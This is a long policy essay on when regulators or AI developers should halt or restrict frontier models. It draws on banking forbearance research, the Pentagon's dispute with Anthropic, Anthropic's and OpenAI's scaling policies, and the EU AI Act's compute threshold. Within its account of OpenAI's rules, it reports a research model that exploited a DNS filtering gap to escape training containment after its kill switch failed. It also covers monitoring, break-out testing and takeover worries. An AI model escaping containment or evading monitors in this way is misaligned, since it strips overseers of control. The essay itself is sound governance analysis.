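In 1991, after American regulators had let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, Congress tied supervisory action to banks' capital levels. Forbearance still has respectable defenders. Kocherlakota and Shim (2005), in *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, asked whether prompt action is always best.

In their model, banks lend to entrepreneurs who put up collateral, such as land. The entrepreneurs' projects are worth finishing, but a lender can enforce repayment only by threatening to take the collateral. If land prices collapse for reasons unrelated to the projects, banks can no longer collect what they are owed. The regulator can close the projects early, which wastes some of their value, or let them continue and use taxpayers' money to cover the depositors' losses.

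The best policy depends on how likely the collapse was beforehand. If it was unlikely, taxpayers can collect enough in insurance premiums during good years to pay for the rare bad one, so the regulator should forbear. If it was likely, premiums come in too seldom and taxpayers would not agree to insure every loss, so the regulator should close some projects. In at least some versions of the model, it should do so as soon as it is certain that taxpayers will have to pay. The case for closure also requires that closing early not waste too much.

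Most of the conditions for forbearance don't hold when an AI model crosses a warning threshold. The crossing is seldom a surprise, because developers write thresholds for capabilities they expect to reach. Unlike a fall in land prices, it is also evidence about the project itself. Developers don't generally pay premiums into a fund for victims of missed alarms, and such a fund couldn't compensate people who had died. The case for forbearance is stronger when a developer misses a duty because of an unlikely outside event, such as the sudden bankruptcy of its auditor. A short extension would then be reasonable if nothing else suggested the model was dangerous.

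Morrison and White defend forbearance on different grounds. In their model, depositors can't judge banks for themselves and rely on the regulator to screen out bad ones. When the regulator closes a bank, depositors learn that the screening was worse than they thought and may withdraw their money from other banks that were worth keeping. A regulator who wants to protect the public may therefore do better by secretly supporting the weak bank. Morrison and White point to Northern Rock, a British bank that suffered a run after the Bank of England publicly announced emergency funding. Two larger British banks, HBOS and RBS, received secret loans and had no such run.

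Even in this model, secret forbearance is useful only to a regulator with a middling reputation. If the regulator is highly trusted, the other banks survive the bad news anyway. If the regulator is very poor at screening, the banks it has approved aren't worth saving. People who expect secrecy are also less willing to deposit money. Morrison and White recommend limited discretion and forced transparency for a regulator that starts with a weak reputation.

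A new AI regulator might well have the middling reputation the banking model requires. But for that model to apply, halting one AI system would also have to drive users away from other, safer systems, and their leaving would have to do serious damage. AI users have less reason to panic than depositors, because they don't lose their savings by being the last to leave. Secrecy is also more dangerous in AI, because the people at risk from a cyberattack or an engineered virus may never have used the system and can't protect themselves from a danger the regulator is hiding.

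Schilling (2018), in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, gives a third reason for regulators to wait. If depositors expect the regulator to step in after only a few withdrawals, they run earlier to get their money out first. China's circuit breaker had the same problem. For AI, applying a new duty to models already on the market would address this problem better than delaying the duty.

### Pressure on AI regulators

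The people best able to judge frontier models mostly work for the few companies that build them. A regulator can hire some of them, and Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can test models well. But the bank study suggests that an authority short of skilled staff will be lenient even without regulatory capture, because its examiners overlook problems. It also suggests that a strict ban on later jobs in industry could backfire by discouraging the most capable applicants. These findings may not fully apply to AI, because a bank examiner who annoys one bank could still work for thousands of others, while a specialist in frontier models has only a handful of possible employers.

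Governments also want their own companies to lead. State bank examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and a national AI regulator may be more lenient when a foreign rival seems close. An international body might be stricter because it has no domestic company to protect, although EU governments have often declined to penalize one another for breaking their shared deficit rules.

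Political positions can change within weeks. In September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

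An official who opened a case in September would have had to guess which of these positions would prevail by the time of the decision. The guess would matter a good deal under the FRONTIER Act, which would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss. A review panel under the same pressure would also dismiss more true alarms, and only a few such errors would cancel out the benefit of a review.

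### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Political pressure can also push an authority to overreach. The leading example from 2026 is a dispute over military contracts that involved no capability test or warning threshold, but it shows how an official can use a broad power over an AI developer and how courts respond.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After months of talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in announcements on 27 February and 3 March 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026),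 they also told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The government relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in San Francisco, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
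|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |
| Main reason | The government's record was slim and showed no meaningful threat | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter or restrict Claude |
| Result | Struck down this designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Upheld this designation by 2 votes to 1 |

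The government argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might limit what its model would do. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this in the majority opinion. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes another passage, in which Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. The government also argued about who should decide. When the same appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military buys AI "during an active military conflict",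 as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and violated the constitution, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the government was punishing it for saying so. Judge Rita Lin agreed about the punishment in the San Francisco case, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Anthropic also warned that every federal contractor whose views displeased the government was at risk, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

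The Pentagon has a strong case for not buying Claude but a weaker one for a special designation. A military that can't accept a supplier's conditions should be free to find another, and *Notice & Comment*, a law journal's blog, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier model is hard to predict, and every developer can change its own model. Anthropic stood out because it refused the Pentagon's terms. The majority could treat that refusal as evidence of how the company might behave later, while Lin treated the government's response as punishment for the company's views.

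The broadest orders had the least support, and in the San Francisco case the government's lawyers said that the directives would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for their other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. After the September ruling, the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

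The San Francisco court had temporarily blocked one designation by 26 March, but the other stayed in force for more than six months before the appeals court ruled on it. Anthropic claims the government's actions cost it billions of dollars in lost business. An AI developer under a 90-day halt order could similarly win its case long after the order had expired, so the law should let it ask for a quick, temporary suspension of the order. Courts that defer to the government on national security may still refuse.

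The dispute also gives other developers a reason to hesitate to restrict how governments use their models. An automatic trigger tied to a capability score couldn't have produced the designation, because the reason for it was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

### Pressure on the people who write and run the tests

Automatic triggers don't remove these pressures, because someone still has to write the threshold and run the test. For example, a bank's CAMELS rating helps determine its deposit insurance premium and whether regulators will approve its mergers, so a bad rating has predictable consequences. State examiners who wanted to be lenient could give a better rating instead of waiving those consequences.

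The banks adapted too. Agarwal and colleagues found that some figures in banks' accounts, including expenses and bad loans, began to change in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. Banks can also look for a softer regulator. In 2007, after its regulators had grown more critical, the large mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and came under a different federal regulator.

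An AI developer could similarly ask for a friendlier testing laboratory. A minister who cannot waive an audit could still cut the laboratory's budget or appoint the person who sets the limit on how many tokens a model may use. As with Zero Energy, lowering that limit could sharply reduce a model's score. Few voters would understand such a change, but a minister who publicly cancelled an audit would have to explain why.

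Moving the pressure to an earlier stage still has some value. Kydland and Prescott's problem arises because the government chooses after the developer has acted. If the law fixes the threshold and the test conditions before training starts, the developer can't gain by being unprepared. The law can also limit any later change to models whose training has not yet begun, so that anyone who wants a softer test has to argue for it before seeing the score. With so few frontier developers, though, everyone involved would usually know whose model the change would affect first.

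## What happened when AI developers set triggers for themselves

AI developers have been setting triggers for themselves since 2023, and some of their models have reached those triggers. METR, a group that tests AI models, reviewed twelve companies' safety policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight, as Anterola and colleagues report. Usually the company that sets the threshold also interprets the tests, makes the decision and bears the consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most informative records, because both have had to decide what to do about models near a threshold.

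### How Anthropic's trigger became less mechanical

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it understood the dangers better. The company also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act.

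Parts of the first version of Anthropic's policy were fairly mechanical. Anthropic specified tests in advance and had to repeat them every three months. The tests had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from the threshold. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one area around the sixfold buffer. It considered the risk minimal in every case. That is plausible for the three-day delay, but a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can miss the capability it is meant to detect.

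Version 2.0 replaced much of this in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company worried that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or give warning too early. The new version instead required an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This resembles a presumptive trigger, since the stricter safeguards apply unless someone can make the case, but Anthropic both made the case and judged it. A model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own had automatically triggered higher safety standards, but under Version 2.0 it led to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards.

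In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included tighter security against theft and classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers. This is the best evidence that a self-imposed trigger can work, because the duty took effect without proof that the model had this capability. Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers. OpenAI took the same approach later that year, treating GPT-5 as if it had reached the company's High level for biological risk while saying it lacked definitive evidence that it had.

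Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month the standard first applied. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that such a theft would not significantly affect the risk. A regulator might well have accepted that argument, but Anthropic could make the change without outside approval.

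### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. One reason was what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity" in its test results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

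Tests of automated research were ambiguous too. One threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before releasing version 3.0, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this job, but said ruling that out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk as an extra precaution.

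Anthropic also complained that governments had acted slowly and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. That complaint is already dated, because members of Congress introduced two bills in July that include emergency powers over AI models. The third reason, which has held up better, was that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for higher levels alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

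A trigger that imposes burdensome obligations also gives a developer a reason not to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists this among the company's justifications for the change. Karnofsky, who had proposed the "limit eval" in 2024, led the rewrite.

The cutoff formula for false and missed alarms shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose escalating against a dangerous model would prevent a loss of 20, of which the developer would bear only 2. If the duty costs the developer 0.1, it gains by declaring the threshold crossed once the probability of danger exceeds 0.1/2.1, or about 5%. If the duty is a pause that costs 10, the developer's cutoff is 10/12, or 83%, while society's is 10/30, or 33%. At any probability between 33% and 83%, the developer does better by not declaring the threshold crossed, even though a pause would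 benefit society.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Anthropic's history. It was cautious about ASL-3, which it could implement at "reasonable costs", and reconsidered before it reached the expensive levels. Williams and Freund do not allege that it ever withheld a finding. Anthropic removed the incentive to withhold one by removing the duty to pause, which makes little sense if the duty was worth having. It could instead have kept the duty and let someone who would not lose money from a pause decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic says there are not yet any well-established organisations even to review its risk assessments.

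### Criticism and a partial defence

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, and wrote in a personal capacity. They first reacted negatively to the change, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old commitment, doing so would have damaged the company's reputation. A pause would also have given governments a credible warning. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead.

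They also fear that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will now weaken them without adding anything in return. Anthropic did add a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. But it sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund would have liked Anthropic to also make some unconditional promises that would be easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff working on the safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

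On closer reading, Williams and Freund became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't follow. The old promise also had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version extended it to cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause and relied on this clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Williams and Freund also point out that none of the existing safeguards became weaker.

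The escape clause makes it hard to say that Anthropic broke a firm promise, although the company did little to correct people who thought the promise was firm. The change in the default matters more. Previously, strict safeguards applied unless Anthropic found that a competitor was being less careful. Now the stricter safeguards apply only if Anthropic finds that its competitors have adopted them or that it has a clear lead. A company seldom knows exactly what its rivals are doing, and Anthropic can now continue despite that uncertainty, whereas the old policy required it to stop.

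### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires the company to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, whatever other companies do. Anthropic's commitments to delay development apply only to a "highly capable" model and depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
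|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until it matches their protections |
| A competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

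The last situation is probably the most likely, and it is also the most dangerous. Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automated research is a plausible reason. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), a doubled year would bring an 81-fold increase. Despite its numbers, the threshold still requires a good deal of judgment, because someone has to estimate what the rate would have been without AI.

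Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. Otherwise, the policy requires one only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the company has redacted so much of the report that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. People inside Anthropic's governance structure decide whether both conditions hold.

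Developers can also change the thresholds. As Anterola and colleagues describe, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that "many models already" gave the kind of "significant help" mentioned in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, if the words were read literally. It thought that reading missed the risk it cared about and said it would probably revise the wording. It did so in May, in version 3.3. The threshold now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. The revision also made the threshold stricter in one way, because the new text covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old text required damage "far beyond" that. If the old wording had been in a statute, a regulator could have held Anthropic to its literal meaning until the legislature changed it.

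### A stronger model with no trigger

In April 2026, two models with strong hacking abilities appeared within about two weeks of each other. Anterola and colleagues compare how each developer's policies applied to its model.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and date | Anthropic, 7 April | OpenAI, 23 April |
| Full completions of The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
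| Cyber threshold in the developer's policy | None | High |
| What the policy set in motion | Nothing | Deployment safeguards |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards, started a programme for trusted users and published its test results. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. The test results are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, because each model had only ten runs and two equally capable models would differ by at least as much as these did about one time in six. However, an outside analysis put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits.

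Anthropic's policy required nothing because it had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 had listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category without resolving the question or giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. If so, the company soon changed its view; by September its chief executive was warning that AI agents might take over the internet.

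Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, initially offering it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Restricting access can be a stronger safeguard than filtering what the public may ask, if it keeps out people who would misuse the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that access would have to be about 1.5% as open as public access to keep the additional harm from such a model below $1 billion a year.

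The comparison reveals a gap in Anthropic's policy more than a lack of caution. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking its policy, and the policy set no conditions for ending the restrictions. Under the common trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, both models would have required stronger safeguards as soon as they completed the simulated attack.

### OpenAI's rating and its two pauses

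OpenAI's leadership has the final say over the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on safeguards. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one rated Critical also needs them during development. By rating Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, OpenAI accepted duties that applied even if it never released the model. The UK institute's cyber-range results later supported the rating.

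The rating did not cause either of OpenAI's training pauses. The company announced the two-week pause on 18 August, before it had decided on the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, cites the break-in at Hugging Face and, separately, the preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Neither was a test result that required a two-week pause, so OpenAI had to choose what to stop and for how long.

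OpenAI's September pause followed a containment failure. On 20 September, the company was training an internal research model on a search task, using a stored copy of the web so the model wouldn't need the live internet. The model found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the "kill switch" failed.

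OpenAI stopped the run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume only after confirming the repair and doing more adversarial testing of the system. Work resumed on 1 October.

In this case the automatic step failed, but the discretionary one worked. The decision to pause was easier because OpenAI had written down the assumptions behind its safety argument, which were that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the model's escape disproved the first assumption. A rule-maker could create a similar trigger, without a benchmark, by making permission to train lapse when an assumption behind it proves false.

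OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Training would then stop by default unless the developer produced the documentation. OpenAI still describes full safety cases, with evidence for each step of the argument, as an aspiration.

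### What OpenAI has made automatic

OpenAI set out its current rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitors every internal use that involves tools. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), describes how the halt works. A central system called Control Room tracks research jobs and blocks a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The servers that run the model carry out the order, so research teams don't need to build their own off switches. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop producing output. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the live internet, the system automatically alerts the security team and pauses the run.

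| Step | Automatic or chosen |
|---|---|
| New restrictions on work with Astra, 7 August | Chosen, before any finding |
| Two-week pause in some training, August | Chosen |
| Critical rating for Astra, 1 September | Chosen, on the evidence, though the framework then required stronger safeguards |
| Shutdown of the run that reached the internet, 20 September | Meant to be automatic, but the mechanism failed and OpenAI stopped the run |
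| Wider pause after the escape | Chosen |
| Return to training, 1 October | Chosen, under conditions OpenAI had set itself |
| Pause of a run that reaches the internet, since November | Automatic |
| Halt through Control Room, since November | Someone chooses to give the order, and the system then carries it out |

The automatic pause addresses the September failure better than the 35-second limit does. Most of the delay in September came between the alarm and the stop, and the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. But OpenAI also had an automatic shutdown in September, so confidence in the new one depends on how well it is tested. The company tests the containment by having its strongest models try to break out, but accepts that it can't guarantee a more capable model would fail to do so.

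OpenAI's only automatic triggers respond to events a computer can detect, such as a forbidden network connection, and the consequence is some lost time on one training run. Automatic triggers make sense here because a false alarm does little harm and a person may react too slowly. OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to halt a whole model or most of the company's research, and they can change the rules.

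### Proposals to slow down, without a trigger

On 12 September, eight days before the escape, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to make models safer.

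Amodei outlined a plan with three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access.

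Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators access to OpenAI too, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also endorsed Amodei's call. The four biggest laboratories all backed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya objected that the plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

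The outline names no test result, rate of progress or incident that would start a slowdown, and Berkowitz reports none from Altman. Amodei says that pacing means taking "adequate time" to make models safe, with outside evaluators confirming it, and not halting training. Somebody would have to decide how much time was adequate. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, came closer to a trigger when she called for a law that would require testing and let the government block the most advanced models if they "prove to be unsafe", but she did not define unsafe.

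Embedded evaluators could still make existing triggers more reliable. They would see test results that a company might prefer not to disclose, and they could tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed its threshold for automated research. If every leading company admitted them, they might also provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on. As Amodei describes the role, though, they would verify and report but could not order a halt.

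In a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon". It had outlined them by 1 December 2026, the date of an analysis titled *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Developers would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

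OpenAI does suggest a measurement, perplexity, for use alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the n words or word fragments that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives each correct fragment of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. Developers can measure perplexity during training, well before they know what the finished model can do. To compare models, they would have to use the same text, keep it out of everyone's training data and allow for differences in how companies divide text into fragments. Even then, perplexity has much the same weakness as training compute, because prediction can improve steadily while a dangerous ability increases suddenly.

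## Presumed escalation and rebuttal in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines all three kinds of trigger, and Anthropic and OpenAI can't rewrite it as they can their own policies. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP automatically requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The law also presumes that the model belongs in a stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", unless the developer shows otherwise. The Commission can put a smaller model in the same class at its discretion.

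According to the European Commission's FAQ on these rules, the developer of a model in the stricter class must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

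EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that they postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027. They did not change the compute threshold or the procedure for contesting it.

### Passing 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, places a model in the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It presumes that any model above the compute threshold has them.

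The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating training compute:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of it. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so training passes 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days and reaches 1.2 × 10^25 after about 35.

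The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run starts. The developer in this example would therefore have to notify the Commission before training began.

The computing total covers more than the main training run. If a developer privately generates 100 training samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. The computing used to train a larger model also doesn't count towards a smaller model distilled from it, so distillation remains a way to stay under the threshold.

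The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and never notify anyone. If the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25, the true figure may be 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

### What a developer has to show

To avoid the stricter class, a developer must argue in its notification that its model should be exempt. Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets it present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model stays in the class.

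The more promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. To support it, the European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's size, its training data and the tools it will use. The Commission assesses whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. A developer therefore has a better chance of rebutting the presumption for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

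That test is not very clear. "Calling into question" suggests that serious doubt is enough, but Article 52 requires the developer to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The comparison also changes over time, because the Commission judges a model against the most advanced models at the time of notification. A model that would have led the field in 2024 could be unremarkable by 2027, so a developer just above the threshold should find the argument easier to make each year. This keeps the class from filling up with ordinary models. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous when other models are better at it. The Commission partly addresses this in its questions and answers on the Act, where it mentions that society may adapt to more advanced models. Defences against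 some cyberattacks will probably improve in that way, but it is harder to be confident about defences against biological weapons.

A developer can also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has left little room for this argument, because it refuses to count planned or existing safeguards. A developer could argue that very few people will have access to the model, but the Commission might well treat restricted access as a safeguard too.

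Under the EU's approach, good safeguards help a developer fulfil its duties, but they can't take the model out of the class in which those duties apply. This is sensible, because safeguards can fail and the developer should have to keep checking them.

While a developer contests the classification, the model stays in the class and the duties still apply. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, but a delay does not create a gap in protection. If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the developer respond and see the Commission's file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

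### Designating a smaller model

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, which the Commission says has 60 independent experts. Article 90 allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter class. The panel must give the relevant facts and its reasons.

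An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Read literally, that means 31 votes out of 60 regardless of attendance, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. This is a demanding rule for an alert that only requires suspicion and imposes no duty on anyone. Even if ten specialists in biological risk all supported an alert, they would still need 21 colleagues from other fields to agree.

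The Commission "may" use its investigative powers after an alert, once it has informed the AI Board, which represents the member states. It doesn't have to designate the model, and Article 90 sets no deadline for its response.

If it does consider designation, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists seven:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets)
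- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't weight these criteria, but it does contain its own presumption about one of them. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could still decide that such a model wasn't capable enough to designate.

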